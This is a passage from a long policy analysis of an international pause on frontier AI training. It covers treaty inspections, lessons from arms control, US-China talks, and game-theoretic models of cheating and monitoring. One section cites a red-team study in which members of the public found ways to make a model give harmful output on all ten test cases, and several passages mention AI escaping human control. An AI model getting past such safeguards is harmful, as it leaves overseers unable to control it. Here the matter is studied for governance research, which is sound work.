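5. Members restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
6. As a last resort, a member may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy the data centre.

A government could request an inspection immediately, but if it waited for an explanation first, the second and third steps would take at least six days. In that time, 10,000 hidden chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the cap. The deadlines are still much shorter than those in most arms treaties. Inspectors who found 10,000 undeclared chips would also have proof of a violation, even if the operator had deleted every file.

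The bigger problem is that the Council must be unanimous. If American intelligence found a suspicious site in China, China could veto the inspection and block any finding against itself. The United States could do the same. On paper, it would be easier for either superpower to attack the other's data centre than to inspect it, because a military strike does not need the Council's approval. A member with credible evidence can act in an emergency, and the Council reviews the action afterwards, again by consensus.

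The drafters could fix this by giving each country a yearly quota of inspections that the other cannot refuse. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

#### The risk of war

The draft sets limits on the use of force. The attacker must publicly name its target and say what would make it stop. It may not take territory or try to replace the government, and other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action. But a nuclear-armed country under attack may not keep such a promise, or believe that the attacker will stop at one building. The UN Charter recognises a right to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, so the draft also stretches the usual reading of the Charter.

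Scher and colleagues reply that governments might attack dangerous AI projects with or without an agreement. They think clear rules would deter violators and make misuse of force less likely. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that inspections and dispute procedures give worried governments an alternative to war. This point is a good argument for the early steps and a reason to remove the veto on inspections.

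Military force, the last step, has a poor historical record. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then pursued a secret weapons programme, most of which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over banned weapons that turned out not to exist. A mistake about an AI project would be at least as easy to make, because a hidden data centre can look like an ordinary factory from outside. Strikes also work best against large, known sites, which a careful violator would avoid having.

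### Countries that stay out

In a reply to critics, MIRI argues that the agreement does not need every country to join. A coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could keep everyone else from building a frontier model. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computers for approved purposes, and poorer members would get help with the costs. Countries that stayed out could not buy chips or the machines to make them, and members would refuse to import their AI services. Researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work could face arrest, while the coalition would pay other researchers to do safer research.

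The argument is strong for countries that have few chips today. No small state could replace ASML, TSMC and the three makers of fast memory. Members could also stop outsiders from renting their chips, as Moonshot's abandoned deal in Indonesia suggests.

It is weaker for countries that already have chips. MIRI says their stock will shrink as chips wear out, but this would happen slowly. A country with 10,000 H100s that lost a tenth of them each year would still have about 5,900 after five years, enough to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in five days. A run of that size might be harmless, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP with today's algorithms would take those chips more than 13 years.

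Better algorithms could shorten that dramatically. Scher and colleagues put the historical saving in compute at a factor of three each year:

5 years at the full rate: 3⁵ = 243 times less compute

5 years at a quarter of that rate: 3¹·²⁵ ≈ 4 times less compute

The 5,900 chips could match the 10²⁷ run in about 20 days at the full rate, but would need almost three and a half years at a quarter of that rate. The rate would probably be much lower than before, because most of the world's researchers and chips would be inside the coalition. MIRI's argument therefore depends on the research ban and on where researchers live, as well as on chips.

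It also depends on China joining. MIRI says that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could make it virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art chips. Without China, the coalition would face a country with its own labs, chip designers and factories, which it could slow down but probably not stop. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was already producing 7-nanometre processors for Huawei's phones in 2023, despite American controls.

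MIRI points to North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats countries that pursue forbidden weapons. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but this did not settle the conflict, and they attacked the country again in 2026. Limiting the number of countries that have a dangerous weapon usually helps, even if some still get it. But if MIRI is right that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, an agreement would have to prevent every attempt to build one.

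### What arms control can teach

#### Missiles

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each side declared its missiles and where it kept them, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of 2,692 by mid-1991. At first, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year, the same number as in MIRI's draft, and the other side could not refuse them. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors could count AI chips leaving a factory in much the same way.

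Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied it. Officials argued for years, but no inspector had the right to check. The United States left the treaty in 2019. An AI agreement should therefore keep its inspections running for as long as its limits apply.

Inspectors under the INF Treaty had a simpler job than AI inspectors would have. Any missile of the banned kind was a violation, whereas an AI chip can be used for both legal and illegal work. There are also about 20 million frontier AI chips, and their owners would keep using them. The treaty offers little guidance on hidden sites, because its inspectors could visit only places on an agreed list.

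#### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer match, because most of the chemicals it covers have ordinary uses. Governments declare weapons stocks and chemical plants, and inspectors check quantities, equipment and samples. They confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons by July 2023. They also make about 240 routine visits a year across roughly 5,000 civilian plants, so most plants go years without one. A large data centre could exceed a compute cap within days, so it would need inspectors on site all the time.

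No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, probably because the accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could expect a demand for an inspection in return. MIRI's draft agreement has the same drawback. A fixed quota of inspections that both sides used every year would help, because each visit would look less like an accusation.

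Syria's case shows how the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with cheating. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The United States, Britain and France had already bombed Syrian sites in 2018, without authority from the convention.

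Chemical inspectors also have an advantage over AI inspectors because traces of a nerve agent can remain in soil or on equipment long after someone has removed the agent itself. An operator can send a copy of an AI model elsewhere, then delete the original from a data centre in minutes.

#### Nuclear material

The IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium. Each country reports how much it has, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and leave cameras running. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and aims to notice within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing. This is difficult at large plants. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho can in principle separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1% measurement error would come to 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs.

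Inspectors of computing would face almost the same problem. At a site with 100,000 chips, an unverified 1% of a month's computing could hide a training run at MIRI's cap. The IAEA handles this by combining its accounts with seals and cameras, and a compute inspectorate would have to do the same.

In 1992 the IAEA found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection the next year, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. The IAEA had asked governments for wider access to undeclared sites after discovering Iraq's secret programme, and in 1997 it approved a model agreement to provide that access.

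Other countries had 13 years to respond between North Korea's refusal of inspections and its first nuclear test. If a violator of an AI pause already had chips, it could overtake the frozen frontier much faster, which is called breakout. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and say that destroying all AI chips might lengthen breakout to a decade or more, but they chose to monitor the chips instead so that people could keep using existing models.

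The NPT also places fewer demands on the strongest countries. It lets five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, and inspectors see little of their programmes. Under an AI pause, the United States and China would have to accept more intrusive inspections than any other country.

### Whether either power would accept a freeze

Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that Washington would not accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was complying, and that Beijing would not stop while American firms were ahead. He thinks an AI agreement can use the red lines and crisis channels of nuclear arms control but not its methods of enforcement, because data, algorithms and skilled people are spread across the world economy.

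Inspectors can examine the data centre that trains a model, although Amir is right that they cannot examine the model itself as they would a reactor. The United States could probably detect a Chinese site of 10,000 chips without China's help. The two governments might therefore accept a cap high enough that only very large clusters could exceed it. Amir's objection is much stronger against a cap as low as MIRI's, because a hundred chips could exceed it within a year and neither government could be confident of finding them.

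Beijing would still object even if verification were perfect, because MIRI's draft lets countries keep running their existing models, so American labs would keep any lead they had when the pause began. Americans could object that they would lose the chance to extend that lead, and Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead". In return for signing, China might want access to American models or a cap that let its own labs catch up first.

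Amir would rather begin with limits that help each country whether or not its rival observes them. A country that lets an automated system start a war endangers itself, so it has a reason to keep a person in control. A crisis hotline also helps both sides. These measures would reduce the risk of war, but labs could keep training as fast as before.

### Where the talks stand

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026 for a summit that ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In separate statements, the two governments announced regular talks about AI and a channel for reporting incidents (both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

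Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

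| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet by November | An "AI Dialogue", to meet in November | Yes, in separate statements |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Yes, in separate statements |
| Military decisions | Humans always involved | AI should stay under human control | Not Bessent's version, according to Voice of America |
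| Limits on training | None announced | None announced | No |

The American and Chinese accounts use different names for the technology, which shows how little common text there is. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua, China's official news agency, wrote only of "artificial intelligence" in *Urgent* (2026). If the two governments cannot agree on a name, they would find it hard to define a forbidden training run.

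The Shenzhen results are even vaguer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that Washington had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. The understanding covers more than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which applied only to decisions to use nuclear weapons, but both governments confirmed the 2024 agreement in writing.

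An incident channel is useful only if both governments answer it during a dispute. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China also suspended nuclear arms talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. If an AI agreement stopped working during every dispute over Taiwan, it would fail when both sides most needed it.

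#### Steps towards a full agreement

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their whole draft at once. An appendix describes one possible path, which they call hypothetical:

1. The two leaders jointly renounce certain uses of AI, including being the first to use it for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips and studying verification.
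2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and warn each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways to check chips.
4. They put the full agreement into effect and bring in other countries.
5. They use the time to work on alignment and on social problems such as unemployment.
6. They build superintelligence once they consider it safe.

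By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed on a channel from the second stage but had not made the first stage's joint declaration. A practical next step would be for them to warn each other about large training runs, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. The warnings would not slow either side down, but each could compare them with its own intelligence and ask about any large run the other had not announced.

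#### Other governments

China has generally wanted international institutions for AI, though not a halt. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with an emphasis on sharing the technology. The following month, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments on how to govern it. An American official told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies. Britain has also been cautious. It brought the United States and China to its 2023 AI safety summit, but joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration that about 60 countries supported in Paris in February 2025.

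Amir thinks middle powers such as Australia could draft rules that the two rivals would not propose to each other. The Netherlands and Japan have more direct influence, because their companies make machines that chip factories need. Both countries restricted exports of advanced machines to China in 2023 after months of American pressure, so supplier countries can be persuaded to join a coalition even when their companies lose sales.

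## How long a pause could last and how it would end

If the United States and its allies paused without China, the pause could last only about as long as the American lead. Once a lab outside the agreement caught up, it would set the pace of AI progress, and the paused labs would fall behind without slowing that progress. If every country joined, there would be no lawful competitor, and the pause could last as long as governments could still detect a secret project in time to respond.

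### The lead of the labs that stop

One of the smallest recent estimates of the lead is about three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the scores of the best open-weight models on 3 December and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached them. This was 93 days earlier for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, and 177 days earlier for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. Amodei puts the lead over Chinese labs at six to twelve months at most, which is a longer and vaguer estimate.

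The estimates differ partly because people measure different skills. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January, but its analyst Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap in cybersecurity in October. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests hacking skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete and finds a gap of 4.4 months, though Mozilla favours open models and has a reason to prefer a small gap.

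Estimates of how far open models lag also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident, so secret tests are probably a better guide to how long a pause could last.

Release dates leave out some of the lead. Anthropic finished training Mythos in January but did not release the preview until April, according to the blog Noahpinion. A competitor that matched Mythos three months after its release would really have been six months behind. But Chinese labs may also have private models, which Raschka's method does not count. Any such figure also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap has grown by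 one day each day since.

#### Why a stopped leader keeps its lead for longer

A follower that is six months behind would probably need more than six months to catch a leader that had stopped. Followers learn from the leader's published methods, former employees and model outputs, and a stopped leader gives them less and less to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of AI competition, calculates the effect for a follower that was keeping pace until the leader stopped:

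catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. If copying accounts for 80% of the follower's progress, u is about 4 and the catch-up time is about twice the lead. A lead of three months would then allow a pause of six months, and a lead of twelve months would allow two years. If the follower copied nothing, the catch-up time would equal the lead. Nobody has measured the 80%, which Gan inferred from the AI Futures Project's figures of a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time.

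The leader can lengthen this time by making itself harder to copy. In a fuller version of the model, halving the rate at which knowledge spreads adds 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. For an American pause, security and defences against distillation might therefore add more time than slowing the growth of China's chip supply. Anthropic wants both, and in May it described a scenario in which the United States closes the loopholes in chip controls and cracks down on distillation, leaving American labs 12 to 24 months ahead, according to The Decoder.

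A poorly designed slowdown could increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan tested a rule that makes a lab do its research with a model several months old, much like Amodei's waiting period. The rule lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 68%, but raises the total chance for both countries from 80% to 87%. It delays the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. The percentages are inputs and outputs of a scenario, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size.

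The US lead over China is long enough for Amodei's plan only if the plan needs just a little extra time. Lifland reads Amodei's second essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. He disagrees because he thinks reducing the risk that much would take many years. He would pause AI research at once, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. On this view, a pause by American labs alone is mainly a way to allow time to negotiate a deal.

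### Better algorithms and hidden chips

Under a pause that binds everyone, the main threat is someone who trains in secret. Their target stands still while better algorithms shrink the work needed to reach it. The time a hidden cluster needs is

days = C × 2^(−t/h) ÷ (n × 3.5 × 10¹⁹)

where C is the FLOP that the frontier model originally took, t the number of months since the pause began, h the number of months in which the required compute halves, and n the number of hidden H100s.

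Suppose, for illustration, that training a model at the frozen frontier took 10²⁷ FLOP and that a violator has 10,000 hidden chips. The table shows how long the violator's training run would take from each start date if the compute needed to match that frontier halves every 8, 16 or 32 months.

| Run starts | Halving every 8 months | Every 16 months | Every 32 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 7.8 years | 7.8 years | 7.8 years |
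| After 1 year | 2.8 years | 4.7 years | 6.0 years |
| After 2 years | 1 year | 2.8 years | 4.7 years |
| After 3 years | 4 months | 1.6 years | 3.6 years |
| After 5 years | 16 days | 7 months | 2.1 years |

If the compute needed to match the frozen frontier halves every eight months, a violator's quickest plan is to wait two years for better methods and then train for one. The cluster would match the frontier three years into the pause, and inspectors would have no forbidden training run to find during the first two. If the compute needed halves every 32 months, the earliest the cluster could match the frontier is about six and a half years into the pause.

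The eight-month halving time is the historical estimate for language models, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 14 months. Scher and colleagues' threefold saving each year is nearly the same rate. OpenAI researchers found slower progress in image recognition, where the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months until 2019. In 2025, MIT researchers argued that much of the efficiency gain in language models appears only in large training runs, and that small models have improved far more slowly. If they are right, a small hidden cluster would gain less from new algorithms than the table suggests.

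These rates all come from a world where the research is legal. A research ban would slow progress, perhaps a great deal, so the right-hand column may be closest to the rate under a well-enforced pause. But AI now does much of the research, which could raise the rate if violators kept capable models and enough chips to run them.

Hidden chips multiply the effect. With 100,000 of them, the violator could match the frontier in about nine and a half months at the start of the pause. After two years of halving every eight months, it would take five weeks. (With stolen weights, the violator could skip the run altogether.)

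Algorithmic progress also affects labs that obey the rules. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that AI would keep improving even under a compute cap below what labs commonly use, so governments that wanted to hold abilities steady would have to keep lowering the cap. If they started at MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP and halved the cap every eight months, it would reach 10²² in about four and a half years and start to cover hobbyists and university departments. A compute cap alone can therefore sustain a pause for a few years at most, and a longer pause depends on slowing algorithmic research.

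### Gan's agreement clock

More chips, like better algorithms, can shorten a pause. In Gan's model, an agreement between two countries can fail simply because they keep installing chips.

In one scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. Compute keeps doubling every six months. A research programme with four times the compute moves twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. If the follower cheats, it advances through its own research and by copying what the leader already has. It needs 12 months to reach the leader's level if it starts when the pause does, 8.6 months if it starts a year later, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The gap between the countries' models is the same at each starting point, but after two years the leader has less than half as long to notice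 and respond as it did at the beginning of the pause.

#### The condition for cooperation

Gan assigns each outcome a value for each country. Surviving is worth 1, and controlling the future is worth another 4. In a race or a joint pause, each country expects half the control, worth 2, so surviving is worth 3 in total.

| What happens | Value to the country | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 | 90% chance of survival × 3, minus costs of 0.2 |
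| Both race | 1.0 | 60% × 3, minus 0.8 |
| It cheats and the other does not respond | 3.2 | 80% × 5, minus 0.8 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 | 80% × 1, minus 0.2 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so both race and each gets 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5. Monitoring can change this in three steps.

1. Someone who discovers cheating must want to respond. Restarting development leads to a race worth 1.0, and waiting is worth 0.6, so the threat to restart is believable.
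2. Cheating must not pay. A cheat who is caught in time gets 1.0 and one who is not gets 3.2. The average falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when the chance of being caught is 32%.
3. Monitoring must be affordable. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so it will not pay more than that.

Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the expected number of discoveries a month, and w the number of months in which a discovery still comes in time. The chance of catching a cheat is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when mw is 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Cooperation is therefore possible only if

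0.383 ÷ w ≤ m ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27

Both conditions can hold only while w, the follower's catch-up time, is at least 6.9 months. It falls below that at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth to either side. Before then, the countries could cooperate, but they might still race because each expects the other to.

#### What the 18.9 months depends on

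| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower is six months behind but has equal compute and copies nothing | Never possible |
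| The follower's time to catch a cheating leader shrinks too | 12.4 |
| AI development takes twice as long at full speed | 19.1 |

Gan admits that the values of survival and control are not based on evidence, and says the month is not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. The cost of 27 is also an assumption, and it affects the result more than almost anything else. In the main example the follower does little research of its own, which makes it slow to catch up. China has strong labs, so the row for a follower with equal compute is somewhat relevant, though China does not have equal compute today.

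The risks in the payoff table are lower than those in Gan's own simulation, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With the simulated risks, a country that caught the other cheating would at first rather wait than join the race, so its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research. Cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Catching up to the frozen frontier benefits a cheat only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance for a cyberattack. In the game, catching up counts as a decisive win, but in the simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months and then restarts still finishes first, at month 39.6.

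A bigger problem with using the result is that monitoring can deter cheating and still leave the countries unsafe. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, the countries would need about 0.19 expected discoveries a month, three and a half times what they are willing to pay for. Governments that feared a catastrophe would presumably pay more, but then the other numbers in the example would also change.

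Most of these doubts don't change the main lesson. A government that looks only at the gap between the two countries' models will overestimate how much time it has, so it should also count chips. If the countries stopped adding compute, the catch-up time would stop falling, which is a good argument for limiting chip production during a pause as well as tracking chips.

### Breakout time and where to freeze

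A country's breakout time is how long it would need to produce enough material for a nuclear bomb. The 2015 deal with Iran limited centrifuges and enriched uranium so that breakout would take at least a year, up from two or three months. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually dropped the limits. By 2024, American officials put the time at one or two weeks.

An AI pause could have a similar target. Governments would ask how long a violator would need to get from today's best models to something catastrophic, rather than whether those models are safe. That time has to be long enough for governments to detect the violation, argue about the evidence, and respond. A year is a reasonable minimum, but because AI progress is hard to predict, governments might aim for two or three years to be fairly sure of having at least one.

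If a pause freezes AI at a higher capability level, a violator has less progress left to make and better models to help with the research, so it needs less time. In Gan's scenario, going from a model that can automate AI engineering to one that outperforms top human experts in every field takes 18 months at full speed. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three, which gives a sense of how much better models could speed up the research. If a pause began at the halfway point, a violator working at full speed would need only about three months to build a model that outperforms top experts in every field.

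Governments could make up for freezing AI at a high capability level by leaving violators fewer chips, but the cuts would have to be large. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, stretching a violator's research from three months to 18 means leaving it about a thirty-sixth of the compute.

Governments could also freeze AI at a lower capability level by deleting the strongest models. This would be unpopular with their users, and it could lower the level only to that of the strongest model whose weights are already public. By Raschka's measure, deleting every closed model stronger than the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro would move the frontier back by only about three months. Each release of a stronger open-weight model raises this minimum, so a government that might want a pause later has a reason to care about those releases now.

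### Deciding when to raise the limit

A pause needs a way to end other than someone breaking it. Finke studied eight treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specified what would count as success and end the treaty. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

Whether a pause has succeeded depends on what its members wanted it to prevent. They may fear AI that escapes human control, engineered pandemics, military AI that upsets deterrence, or mass unemployment. A country worried mainly about pandemics might be satisfied once labs could reliably block dangerous requests, while one worried about loss of control would want to keep the limit. Leaving the treaty's purpose vague makes it easier to sign, but members will then have to argue about its purpose when they consider relaxing the limit.

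Finke assumes a compute limit that rises in steps, and judges the possible conditions for raising it by how well they track the real danger, how easily members can check them, how much freedom they leave each country, and whether earlier treaties have used them.

| Condition for raising the limit | Main attraction | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Anyone can check it | Labs can prepare for the date whether or not the danger has fallen |
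| A period without serious AI incidents | Governments can count incidents | The record of existing models is weak evidence about stronger ones, and someone could stage an incident |
| A single international AI project | It removes the race | A country whose participation is essential could keep the limit in place |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | It is closest to the real aim | Experts disagree about how much is enough |
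| Conditions that members write later | They will know more by then | They sign without knowing the terms |

The progress condition is the best in principle and the hardest to specify. One possible test is whether skilled people can make a model produce harmful output. In a study that Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found methods within five days that worked on all ten. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the limit even though people could still make the model produce harmful output.

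Other possible conditions for ending a pause are a mathematical proof that a model cannot cause certain harms, or a complete account of the concepts a model uses to reach its outputs. Many AI developers think provable safety is out of reach, so a condition that required it might amount to a permanent ban. Labs would work hard to meet the wording of any condition. An expert council could judge whether they had also met its purpose, but governments might not accept the council's view of which risks matter most.

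#### Who decides

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and disruption to society, and the members would have to agree to them. If they had not agreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because that is about how quickly a company has built a large data centre, so members could respond if an outsider suddenly began one. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, which protects the other members better but keeps members bound for longer while an outsider catches up.

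The arrangement is weakest when the members disagree. An extension needs agreement, so a country that wants to resume training can reject every proposal until the five years run out. If the limit instead stayed until everyone agreed to raise it, the most cautious member could keep it forever. Finke suggests that approval from a chosen group of members could be enough, but two countries matter most, and the group would almost certainly include both.

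A compromise would be a small default increase, such as raising the limit by a fixed amount each year if the members could not agree. Either country could then gain something from negotiating. Five years is also far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example, so the members could keep the agreement that long only if monitoring became much cheaper or compute grew much more slowly.

### The jump when training resumes

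Labs would finish a long pause with far more chips than they had at the start. This objection, known as compute overhang, is stronger than it was in 2023 because AI now speeds up AI research. Under Gan's assumptions, the jump after a pause could be large.

| Length of pause | Compute at the end | Time needed for 18 months' worth of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 18 months |
| 1 year | 4× | 11 months |
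| 2 years | 16× | 6.5 months |
| 3 years | 64× | 3.6 months |

Fast progress after a pause would give testers and regulators little time to react to each new model. If most of the danger comes from AI gaining unfamiliar abilities quickly, a badly planned restart could undo much of what the pause achieved.

The usual proposal is to raise the limit on training compute gradually. If the limit started at 10²⁵ FLOP and tripled every six months, it would reach 10²⁷ in about two years. Governments could test the new models before each increase and use the results to decide how large the increase should be.

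A limit on the size of each run would not be enough, because a lab with 64 times the chips could carry out many permitted runs at once, try thousands of ideas and find better algorithms much faster than before. Governments would also need to limit total research compute, as Larsen and Dean propose. The full inspection system would have to stay in place for years after the pause officially ended, when political support for funding it might be weaker.

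Having fewer idle chips would also help. Gan treats the growth of compute as fixed, but companies would probably buy fewer chips for training if they could not train. Existing contracts would keep deliveries coming for a while, and customer demand would still justify many purchases. Chips that serve customers can switch to research within days, so the drop in purchases only partly answers the objection. A cap on chip production would do more, because it would both slow Gan's clock and reduce the jump, but it would also limit the supply of AI services that everybody is still allowed to use.

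### Whether safety research would suffer

Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that alignment research needs feedback from real models. Researchers try a method, see what goes wrong and improve it. If the models stop changing, researchers may solve problems specific to current models and miss those that appear in later ones. A pause could also cut the revenue that pays for much of this research, and strict security would slow work that needs direct access to model weights.

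The objection has weakened since 2023, when Amodei also thought the models were too primitive to teach researchers much. Researchers still have much to learn from today's models, and would still have access to them during a pause. The pacing that Amodei now favours would let models keep improving, so it answers Belrose's concern better than a freeze does.

It is uncertain how much a pause would speed up safety research. In Gan's scenario, labs normally use 50% of their compute for capability research and 5% for safety. If a pause moved all of that 50% to safety, safety research would have eleven times the compute but progress only about 2.2 times as fast, because half of normal progress in the model needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns. Safety research may be limited more by the number of people with good ideas than by compute, in which case a pause would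 help mostly by giving those people more time.

In the simulation, those months still reduce the risk a lot. A race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, compared with 27% after a joint pause of one year, 7% after two years and 2.3% after three, so most of the benefit comes early. But these figures depend on the assumption that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other. If both countries carry on to the end instead, the risk is 79% after a two-year pause and 99% after a race. Sharing safety research matters much more in that case, because the careful country cannot protect itself from the careless one.

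Lifland does not think a year or two would be enough to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even if labs used AI to speed up the research. Other uses of the time have clearer goals. Software companies could fix security flaws that current models can already find, and health agencies could prepare for engineered diseases. Finke suggests that each government publish plans for how it would act once advanced AI arrives, and prepare for rapid job losses at home. Governments could also finish developing the inspection methods that are not ready, which would make the pause safer to extend.

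Safety researchers would want to freeze AI development later than inspectors would. A stronger frozen model is more useful to study and can do more of the safety research itself, but it also leaves a violator closer to the abilities the pause is meant to prevent. A government that believes current models already show the important problems should freeze early and accept weaker research tools. One that expects the serious problems to appear only in later models has a reason to wait, but its inspectors would have less time to catch a violator.
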